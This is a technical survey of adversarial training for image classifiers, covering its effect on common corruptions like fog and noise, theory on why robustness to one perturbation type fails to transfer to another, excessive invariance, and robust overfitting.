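Ford and colleagues tested the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, which has a training budget of 8/255, on CIFAR-10-C. The table compares it with an ordinarily trained wide residual network. Figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over the five severities. (Their set of 15 includes speckle noise and Gaussian blur, two of the extra corruptions, and leaves out Gaussian noise and frost.)

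| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | +29.1 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | +23.5 |
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | 81.8 | +19.0 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | +15.5 |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | +11.3 |
| JPEG | 77.2 | 85.4 | +8.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3 | 82.1 | +6.8 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 82.8 | +2.9 |
| Snow | 83.3 | 82.6 | −0.7 |
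| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | −0.7 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5 | 83.5 | −2.0 |
| Elastic warping | 84.8 | 81.8 | −3.0 |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | −6.9 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | −15.2 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | −17.7 |
| **Average** | **76.3** | **80.9** | **+4.6** |

Adversarial training helped on eight corruptions and hurt on seven. Most of the losses are no larger than the accuracy it usually loses on unaltered images. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, ran the same comparison and found that accuracy on unaltered images fell nine points, from 96.3% to 87.3%. Accuracy fell by more than that only on fog and contrast, where the losses grew with severity. The adversarially trained model was about eight points behind at the mildest level of each, but at the most severe level it was 30 points behind on contrast (55.3% to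 85.7%) and 32 behind on fog (44.2% to 76.6%).

Yin and colleagues obtained nearly the same scores as Ford and colleagues for the adversarially trained model, but their ordinary model reached only 82.3% on contrast, ten points lower than Ford's. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy on contrast by five points in Yin's paper and 15 in Ford's. It lowered accuracy on fog by about 17 points in both.

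Whether adversarial training helps overall also depends on the metric. Hendrycks and Dietterich recommend the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a model's error on each corruption by a baseline model's error and averages the ratios. Lower is better. Yin and colleagues used their ordinary model as the baseline, which gives it an mCE of 100. Adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77% to 81% but worsened the mCE to 108, because the mCE is based on relative changes in error. The ordinary model misclassified only 5% of the brightness images, so an increase to 13% multiplied that error by about 2.6, while the large gain on shot noise only halved an error of 32%.

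### Why noise and attacks are related

Ford and colleagues had a geometric reason to expect the gains on noise. Suppose that a flat boundary separates the images a model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value of an image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model misclassifies. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

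$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23. On CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original, because the noise changes all 3,072 values. A 1% error rate under large random noise thus implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer.

Real networks have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that this prediction was nearly correct for most test images. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from clean images, so it should also reduce errors in noise. They also tested several published defences that other researchers had shown to rely on gradient masking, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

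The MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues is an exception, because its thresholding first layer moves the decision boundary by different amounts in different directions. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, this model scored 78.2% and an ordinary one scored 96.9%. With pepper noise on a fifth of the pixels, it scored 27.5% and the ordinary model 81.4%.

### Noise at one frequency at a time

The geometric argument concerns Gaussian noise and does not explain the losses on fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues looked for an explanation in spatial frequency. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and represent broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and represent fine texture.

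They first measured which frequencies each corruption alters. For every validation image, they subtracted the original from the corrupted version, took the Fourier transform of the difference and averaged the strength of each frequency over all the images. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, but it is high-frequency compared with natural images, which are concentrated at low frequencies. Many blurs also act mainly on high frequencies, because they remove fine detail. Fog and contrast changes act mainly on low frequencies. Fog adds a smooth haze. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the average, so the difference is a faint negative of the original image, with the same mix of frequencies.

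The next step was to test the models with a single wave at a time:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

X is the image and U is a wave pattern with frequency coordinates (i, j), scaled to an L2 length of 1. r is randomly +1 or −1, and v sets the wave's strength. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used v = 4, applied the wave to each colour channel separately, and measured the error rate on 1,000 test images. They repeated this for every frequency and drew the error rates as a square map, with the lowest frequencies in the centre and the highest towards the edges.

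The ordinary model's map shows high error rates everywhere except in a small area at the centre, which represents the lowest frequencies. The maps for the adversarially trained model and for a model trained on Gaussian noise show much lower error rates at high frequencies, but their low-error area at the centre is smaller than the ordinary model's. Tests with filtered random noise of length 8 showed the same pattern. The ordinary model made less than half as many errors as the other two when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but did far worse than them when it contained only high frequencies.

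Yin and colleagues concluded that both kinds of training make a model rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which helps when a corruption damages the detail and hurts when it damages the broad patterns. To support this, they tested a model that had no robustness training, only a filter that removed high frequencies from its input. Compared with the ordinary model, its accuracy rose from 73% to 89% on Gaussian blur and from 68% to 74% on shot noise, but fell from 90% to 82% on fog and from 82% to 69% on contrast. Removing fine detail is therefore enough to produce much of the same pattern of gains and losses.

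One experiment went against the frequency account. Yin and colleagues trained a model with random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The model became more robust to low-frequency waves but worse at recognising objects in fog. At the highest fog severity, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for the ordinary model. Matching fog's frequencies was not enough, probably because fog has a structure that random noise lacks. Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are also harder to ignore because natural images carry most of their content there. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture, so the maps are not universal.

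### A smaller training budget works better

The models in these comparisons were trained with perturbation budgets chosen to defend against attacks. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) varied the budget. Their ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 74.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. L∞ training at the usual budget of 8/255 lowered this to 73.8%, but training at 1/255 raised it to 82.7%. Ford and colleagues had found a gain at 8/255, and Kireev and colleagues attributed the difference to architecture and training settings.

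L2 training shows the effect of the budget on individual corruptions. Figures are again accuracies in percent.

| L2 training budget | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| JPEG | 79.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
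| **Average of all 15** | **74.6** | **78.2** | **83.4** | **79.4** | **73.7** |

Average accuracy is highest at an L2 budget of 0.1, a fifth of the common 0.5. At larger budgets, the loss of accuracy on unaltered images outweighs the gains. Every budget in the table, even 0.01, reduces accuracy on fog and contrast. Kireev and colleagues state that L2 training helped in all four groups of corruptions, but by their figures for individual corruptions, accuracy on the weather group was about half a point lower than with ordinary training, because of fog.

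They also explain why worst-case training can beat noise training. Gaussian noise of a fixed strength places nearly all noisy copies at about the same distance from the original image, so a model trained only on them can overfit to that distance. Their model trained at σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss near that noise level and a higher loss with less noise. Adversarial training also covers all smaller changes. Leaving half the images in each batch unaltered largely fixed the problem, and noise training then reached 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C, above the best L2 result. However, that comparison favours noise training because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions.

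Adversarial training helps little on larger images. On the ImageNet-100 version of the benchmark, ordinary training scored 47.5%, L∞ training 47.7% and L2 training 48.4%, even though Kireev and colleagues had searched for the best perturbation budget. Rusak, Schott and colleagues had earlier found, in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), that L∞ training can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially on fog and contrast. Kireev and colleagues attribute such findings to ready-made models trained with unsuitable budgets. Their own results suggest that a well-chosen budget removes the overall harm on ImageNet images but adds very little robustness.

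The choice of baseline therefore matters when judging whether a new method resists corruptions. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains separate networks on unaltered images, L∞ attacks and L2 attacks, and regularly merges their weights. It reports strong transfer to unseen perturbations, and its main comparisons are with other variants of adversarial training. In experiments by Kireev and colleagues, an undefended model did slightly better on CIFAR-10-C than one given standard L∞ training at 8/255, so a method can beat that baseline and still be no better than an undefended model.

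### When someone optimises the distortion

Adversarial training can make a model robust to random distortions far larger than the perturbations it was trained on. The corruptions in CIFAR-10-C have L2 norms roughly ten times the training budget of 0.1 that worked best for Kireev and colleagues. They point out that robustness to attacks does not extend nearly as far beyond the budget. An adversarially trained model can therefore handle a large random distortion and still fail under a much smaller change chosen by an attacker.

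A method can fail as a defence against adversarial attacks and still help with natural distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, which trains a model to give similar outputs for an image and its adversarial version. Other researchers had already broken this defence. On short sequences of images with slight noise, blur, tilting and similar changes, a model trained this way changed its prediction 41% less often.

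An attacker can turn a natural-looking distortion into an attack with only a little searching. Yin and colleagues found single wave patterns that cut an ImageNet model's accuracy below 10% while leaving the objects recognisable, and an attacker can add such a pattern without access to the model's gradients. Kaufmann and colleagues compared the distortions in ImageNet-UA with and without optimisation. The unoptimised distortions lowered accuracy moderately, much as common corruptions do, but optimising them made accuracy drop sharply. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence of robustness to optimised snow or fog. Fog is a weak point with or without optimisation, since L2 training also did little against optimised fog.

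## Why does robustness to one perturbation type fail to protect against another?

An image feature that is hard to change with one type of perturbation may be easy to change with another. A model that learns to rely on features resistant to L∞ noise can therefore be fooled by a small shift or a few bright pixels that destroy those features. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this happens in a simple artificial dataset and found a clear case of it in a network trained on MNIST. It is less certain how much of the failure on photographs this explains.

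Adversarial training optimizes a model only against changes within a chosen perturbation set, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to changes outside that set. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen attacker as one whose set is strictly larger than the one used in training. The lack of a guarantee doesn't explain why training against one perturbation type sometimes makes a model less robust to others, as training against strong elastic attacks did on ImageNet-100.

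### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh used a model of data from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numerical features:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

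The strong feature x₀ usually equals the label. Each weak feature is almost pure noise, but its average is shifted very slightly towards the label. The constant α sets how informative the weak features are together.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and α is 2, so each has a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the label and a variance of 1. A single weak feature has the right sign only 50.8% of the time. The sum of all 10,000, however, has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 97.7% of the time. If the strong feature is also right 97.7% of the time, a classifier can use either the strong feature or the sum and do equally well on unaltered data.

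An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by 0.04 against the label. This moves the mean of their sum from 200 to −200, so the sum's sign matches the label only about 2.3% of the time. The attacker can move the strong feature only from 1 to 0.96, which leaves its sign unchanged.

By contrast, an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but can change the weak features' sum of 200 by only 2.

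| Classifier uses | Unaltered | L∞ attack (0.04) | L1 attack (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

These two classifiers only illustrate the problem, since a cleverer one might combine both kinds of feature. Theorem 1 rules this out. For every classifier f, with an L∞ budget of 2η and an L1 budget of 2,

$$\tfrac12\left[R(f;S_\infty)+R(f;S_1)\right]\;\ge\;\tfrac12$$

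where R is the error rate when the attacker picks the worst perturbation in the set. A classifier that answers +1 every time also has an error rate of one half under both attacks, so no classifier does better on average than one that ignores its input. Tramèr and Boneh call such a pair mutually exclusive perturbations.

The proof considers inputs whose strong feature indicates +1 while the weak features indicate −1. Such an input could be a +1 example whose weak features an L∞ attacker has reversed. It could equally be a −1 example whose strong feature an L1 attacker has reversed. Both attacks produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, so any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. Let p₊₋ be the probability that f answers +1 on these inputs, and p₋₊ the probability that it answers +1 on the opposite mixture. The accuracies under the two attacks are

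$$A_\infty=\tfrac12\,(1+p_{+-}-p_{-+}),\qquad A_1=\tfrac12\,(1+p_{-+}-p_{+-})$$

and they add up to exactly 1. Other perturbations within the budgets can only lower them further. Nothing in the argument depends on how f works, so a larger network or more training data would not help.

The size of an attack depends on the norm used to measure it. Shifting all the weak features by 0.04 has an L∞ size of 0.04 but an L1 size of 400. Reversing the strong feature has a size of 2 in both norms. The L2 sizes of the two changes are much closer, at 4 and 2. Tramèr and Boneh extend the theorem to other pairs of dual norms (1/p + 1/q = 1, with p below 2). This excludes L2 because it is its own dual.

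The theorem also depends on the budgets. Tramèr and Boneh show that if the L∞ budget drops to 1.5η, which is 0.03 in the example, a single classifier can withstand both attacks on at least 65% of examples, even with an L1 budget of 3. This classifier multiplies the sign of the strong feature by 3 and adds the weak features, scaled to contribute 4 on average. An L1 attacker can flip the sign of the strong feature, leaving an average total of 4 − 3 = 1. An L∞ attacker can reduce the weak features' contribution by 6 but can't flip the strong feature's sign, leaving 3 + 4 − 6 = 1. Both averages still have the correct sign. The conflict between the two kinds of robustness is therefore only partial at these budgets, although it is complete at the nearby budgets used in the theorem.

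### Hiding the strong feature by moving it

Theorem 2 concerns L∞ noise and rotation or translation. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, like pixels, and add some noise to the strong feature. The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them makes no difference to a classifier. A rotation or translation is therefore useful only for moving the strong feature to one of N positions. With translations of up to 3 pixels in each direction, N is 7 × 7 = 49.

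A classifier that uses the strong feature at its usual position is robust to L∞ noise, but a shift puts a weak feature in that position. Summing only the weak features outside the 49 positions where the strong feature can land makes a classifier unaffected by shifts, but L∞ noise then flips its prediction. Searching the 49 positions for the strong feature doesn't solve the problem, because its typical value of 1 or −1 is no larger than the noise in a single weak feature.

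In the proof, inputs whose strong feature indicates +1 look almost the same after a random move as inputs whose strong feature indicates −1. The attacker can therefore make one kind closely resemble the other, which in effect reverses the strong feature. The rest of the argument follows Theorem 1. The average error is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), where N is the number of positions, so it approaches one half as N grows.

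Tramèr and Boneh estimated the bound numerically for N = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features. One classifier can keep its error below 10% under L∞ noise, and a different one can do the same under shifts, but any single classifier has an error of at least about 42.5% averaged over the two types. They therefore describe the two types as nearly mutually exclusive.

### What L∞ training does to an MNIST network

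The thresholds that an MNIST network learns during L∞ training show the same thing happening in a real model. The first layer of such a network contains kernels, small grids of weights that slide over the image. When Tramèr and Boneh inspected them, they found that all but three had very small weights, and each of those three had a single large one. A kernel of this kind simply reads one pixel at a time and passes its value through a function such as

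$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1.34\,(x-0.3)\big),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

In the model Mądry and colleagues released, two filters have a threshold of 0.3 and one has a threshold of 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1, so an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 never switches a filter on or off. An L1 attack with a budget of 10 can turn ten black pixels fully white, which raises the output for each from 0 to about 0.94. The thresholds remove the effect of faint noise across the whole image but do nothing against a few large changes.

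The flat part of the function below 0.3 also masks the gradient from L1 and L2 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around individual digits and found flat areas separated by sharp steps. The gradient-free attacks found adversarial examples in directions at right angles to those that PGD had explored. Li and colleagues had earlier blamed the model's small gradients, but Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients would not explain why PGD works well against the same model under an L∞ limit. Under that limit the filters never switch, so the loss is smooth enough for PGD to follow.

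Gradient masking conceals the failure to transfer but doesn't cause it. It can also make training favor solutions that only appear robust. Under L2 PGD attacks, the L∞-trained model scored 78.1%, higher than the 74.7% of the model trained on those attacks. The L2-trained model would thus have had a lower training loss if it had learned thresholds, but training happened to reach a solution with a higher loss that was also robust to gradient-free attacks. Networks trained on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together did learn thresholds, and part of their apparent robustness to L1 and L2 attacks was false.

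### Each distance has its own best boundary

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) explain the failure through the shape of the boundary between classes. They consider two classes of points on concentric spheres. The most robust boundary lies as far as possible from both classes, so its location depends on how we measure distance.

For L2, it is a third sphere halfway between them. For L∞, all the points within a given distance of a centre form a cube instead of a ball. Place a cube just outside the inner sphere, with one face touching the sphere's north pole, and enlarge it until its corners touch the outer sphere. Its centre is then equally far from both classes in L∞ terms, so it lies on the L∞ boundary. In many dimensions the corners of a cube stick out much further than its faces, so they reach the outer sphere while the cube is still tiny. Let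 Δ be the height of the cube's centre above the pole. For spheres of radius r₁ and r₂ in d dimensions, the corners touch the outer sphere when

$$(d+3)\,\Delta^2+4r_1\Delta=r_2^2-r_1^2$$

The right-hand side is fixed, so Δ shrinks roughly as 1/√d. For radii of 1 and 1.3 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, Δ is about 0.014. The halfway sphere is 0.15 from the inner class, so an L2 attacker would have a boundary more than ten times closer to reach if the classifier had learned the L∞ boundary instead.

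Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that no single boundary can in general be optimal for every norm. In their two-sphere example, however, the L∞ boundary loses most of its L2 robustness, while the L2 boundary loses no guaranteed L∞ robustness. Any change that crosses the L2 boundary, which is the sphere halfway between the two, has an L2 length of at least 0.15 and therefore an L∞ size of at least 0.15/√d. No boundary can guarantee more than that, because points on the diagonal of the two spheres are only 0.3/√d apart in L∞. Kang and colleagues found a similar asymmetry on ImageNet-100, where L2 training gave slightly less robustness to L∞ attacks and somewhat more to all others, but the two-sphere example is too simple to explain this result.

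Schott and colleagues described Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model as overfitting to the L∞ metric. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reject that description, as do Tramèr and Boneh. The model resists L∞ changes on new images, as it was trained to do, and the geometry would lead us to expect its poor L2 robustness. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also expect the best L2 and L∞ decision boundaries to differ for most real data, wherever the classes curve, but they did not prove this.

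### When the budget is too large for the label

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, argue that enlarging the perturbation set to close these gaps creates a different problem, which they call excessive invariance. The model keeps its answer even when the image has changed to show something else. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, because no perturbation can change its answer, but it is useless for telling images apart.

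Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give a general argument in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For a given image, let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a recognisable picture of another class. Simple distances don't match human perception, so some images also have harmless changes larger than ε\*. If the training budget is below ε\*, training leaves out these harmless changes, and the model may fail on them. If the budget is above ε\*, training pushes the model to keep the old label on an image whose correct label has changed. A distance that avoided this problem for every image would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any new image correctly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

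To test this on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues matched each of 100 test digits to the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then altered each test digit to resemble its match, once within an L∞ limit and once by changing as few pixels as possible, and asked 40 people to label the results. In the few-pixel version, which changed about 26 pixels per digit on average, at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label for 55 of the 100 digits. They did so for 21 digits with an L∞ limit of 0.3 and for 37 with a limit of 0.4.

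Tramèr and colleagues then measured how often several models agreed with the raters on the digits whose label had changed.

| Change | Undefended | L∞-trained (0.3) | L2-trained (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| L∞, 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% |

The adversarially trained models did worse than the undefended one in every row. Only the L∞-trained model's score at 0.3 comes from changes within its training budget, and the number of digits is small. Larger training budgets led to less agreement with people.

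They also tested a model proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under every L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered within that limit, the model gave the original label for 96% but agreed with the raters on only 63%. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, and the model agreed with the raters on 12% of those. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as the right one for every altered image.

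Such a model can still score well on ordinary test digits because MNIST is unusually tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in this dataset and survives L∞ noise of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training with rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but models trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended model.

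Excessive invariance involves a change in the correct label, unlike the failures in the two theorems, so the altered digits are not adversarial examples by the usual definition. Excessive invariance explains why training with a larger budget for one perturbation type is a poor substitute for covering other types.

The evidence of excessive invariance on natural images consists mostly of individual examples. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same L2 size was imperceptible. If that distance is on the 0–1 scale, it almost equals the largest L2 training budget of Kang and colleagues, which was 18.8. Tramèr and colleagues also cite work in which an L∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain. In the 2019 ImageNet-UA evaluation by Kang, Sun and colleagues, scores began to fall clearly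 at that L∞ training budget. Excessive invariance may have contributed to the fall, but the experiments with human raters covered only MNIST.

### How well the explanations fit real images

Tramèr and Boneh caution that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize instead that current models learn superficial image statistics that share some properties with the strong and weak features.

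On photographs, at the perturbation budgets researchers use, a network can have some robustness to more than one perturbation type, and a gain against one type need not bring an equal loss against another. Tramèr and Boneh's L1-trained CIFAR-10 network averaged 60% accuracy over L1 and L∞ attacks, while a network that always gave the same answer would score about 10%. Networks trained on both types did slightly better. On ImageNet-100, even light L∞ training more than doubled the score against held-out attacks.

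The strong-and-weak-feature model allows partial transfer when the budgets are smaller. With an L∞ budget of 0.01 instead of 0.04, the mean of the weak features' sum falls only from 200 to 100, and its sign is still right about 84% of the time. A classifier that relied on the weak features because they resist L1 attacks would therefore also resist mild L∞ noise. This loosely fits the ImageNet pattern of gains at small training budgets and losses at large ones. We can't use the model to predict how much transfer to expect, though, because no one can list the strong and weak features of a photograph and measure how large a perturbation it takes to change each one. The model also represents rotation as moving one pixel among unrelated noise, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are closely related.

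Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, show that robustness to some combinations of perturbation types guarantees robustness to others. Suppose that a classifier withstands every change to a CIFAR-10 image with an L1 size of up to 12 and every change with an L∞ size of up to 0.03, the budgets that Maini and colleagues used. Any change with an L2 size below about 0.22 is within at least one of these budgets, so the classifier withstands it too. If the classifier is also linear in the region around the image, the guarantee extends to every mixture of the two kinds of change, and the L2 limit rises to √(12 × 0.03) = 0.6, which is above the L2 budget of 0.5 that Maini and colleagues used.

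Croce and Hein used this result to train networks on four datasets with non-trivial proven robustness to L1, L2 and L∞ changes at once. In ordinary networks, none of the adversarial examples they found with L1 attacks lay within the L∞ set, and vice versa. A network can therefore be robust to two perturbation types even when the two have no adversarial examples in common. The result covers only changes measured by such norms, so it gives no reason to expect protection against rotation or fog.

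More recent measurements also show that training on one perturbation type can either improve or reduce robustness to others. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that training on Gabor noise improved robustness to norm-based attacks and elastic warping, and that L1 training helped against geometric and weather-like changes. Training on JPEG perturbations harmed robustness to other types the most, and training on the wood pattern also harmed it widely. A theory of transfer would have to explain why Gabor noise and the wood pattern have opposite effects, but neither theorem deals with patterns of this kind.

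*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) finds that L2 attacks cause more errors than L∞ attacks in linear classifiers, even after adjusting for their different budgets. This supports the view that an attack's geometry matters as well as its size, but the paper does not measure whether robustness to one attack transfers to the other. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) develops a theory of adversarial training for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and tests it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with attacks that span L1, L2 and L∞. Robust accuracy fell under the wider attack, but the relationships the theory predicts still held.

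## What is robust overfitting, and does it explain the failures on new perturbations?

Robust overfitting occurs when, during adversarial training, a model's robust accuracy falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images. The test images are new but are perturbed in the same way as the training images, so robust overfitting is a separate problem from poor transfer to rotation, warping or other unseen types. In the most direct experiment on the question, robustness to most unseen types kept improving after robust overfitting began.

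### A peak halfway through training

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, training for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). They divided the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8% under 10-step L∞ attacks of up to 8/255, but it then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Accuracy on unaltered test images rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so measuring that alone would not have revealed the decline.

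Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on SVHN (photographs of house-number digits), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. "Best" is the highest value during training, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Type and budget | Best | Final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
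| SVHN | L2, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | L2 | 37.0 | 5.2 | 31.8 |

The ImageNet drops look the most dramatic but are the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues continued training models that another group released, and the results varied widely from one epoch to the next. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 63.0% to 49.5% in the L∞ run, so these models were getting worse in general. Their paper also gives the ImageNet L2 budget as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places.

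The sudden cut in the learning rate affects the shape of the robust accuracy curve but isn't necessary for robust overfitting. Smoother schedules also led to overfitting, and their peak robust accuracy was lower. On SVHN, where training started at a lower learning rate, robust accuracy began to fall before any cut. Widening the network raised the best robust accuracy but left a large gap between the best and final values.

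The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means saving copies of the model during training and keeping the one with the highest robust accuracy on images held out for this purpose. It also changes how earlier results should be read. TRADES (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's outputs for an original image and its altered version. Its reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 had looked like a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% with ordinary adversarial training, using the same architecture and attack, just by choosing the best saved copy. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all the recent algorithms.

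Picking a checkpoint by its test accuracy can overstate how well it performs, so the researchers repeated the experiment on a smaller network, using 1,000 held-out training images to choose the checkpoint. It scored 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (2023) cautions that the accuracy curve is very steep around its peak, which could make early stopping unreliable on smaller or noisier datasets.

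Rice and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting, each at its best setting, and none beat early stopping. Two penalties on large weights gave final robust accuracies of 47.0% and 44.8%, masking out part of each image gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images and their labels gave 50.9%.

### Which training images are to blame?

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) attribute robust overfitting to "one-hot" labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Some training images are close to another class, and an attack moves them closer still, so a less confident answer would be more appropriate. One-hot labels still train the network towards full confidence. After the learning rate falls, the network begins to memorise these hard images, which they argue makes it less robust on new images.

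Two experiments support the idea. In the first, robust overfitting did not occur at small perturbation budgets, as expected if small changes rarely make an image ambiguous. In the second, the researchers trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked the training images by their loss under attack. The rankings agreed closely (Kendall's rank coefficient was 0.85), which suggests that the hard images are a property of the dataset. This evidence is indirect, though, because neither experiment removed the hard images to see whether the overfitting went away.

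Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, did remove them. They scored each training image x by its learning stability, the share of the T training epochs in which the model classified it correctly under attack:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{T}\,\bigl|\{\,t\le T : f_t(x+\delta)=y\,\}\bigr|$$

Here f_t is the model at epoch t, δ is the attack's perturbation and y is the label. An image that the model got right in 150 of 200 epochs scores 0.75. Images with low scores tended to look ambiguous, and the ranking was similar across training methods and architectures. The researchers called these images low-quality and removed them from CIFAR-10, lowest score first. Robust overfitting disappeared after they removed about 30% of the images with PGD training and about 50% with TRADES. Removing the same number of images at random did not eliminate the overfitting, so a smaller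 training set can't explain the result. Under PGD training, removing up to 40% of the images did not noticeably lower the best robust accuracy.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They sorted images by their current loss under attack instead of their history. Leaving out images with a small loss, starting at the beginning of training, prevented robust overfitting. Removing images with a large loss around epoch 100, just before overfitting usually starts, did not. Most of the harm came from images whose loss had become small only after epoch 100. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model is by then so robust that the attack on these images is too weak for it to learn anything useful from them.

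These findings may be partly compatible. A hard image's loss is large early on but becomes small once the network has memorised it, so a rule that leaves out small-loss images would also leave out memorised hard ones. The rule also stops the network from fitting any image very closely, which could itself prevent overfitting. However, overfitting continued after Yu and colleagues removed the large-loss images at epoch 100, which doesn't fit the label explanation so well. Settling the matter would require checking whether the images with low learning stability are the ones whose loss shrinks late in training.

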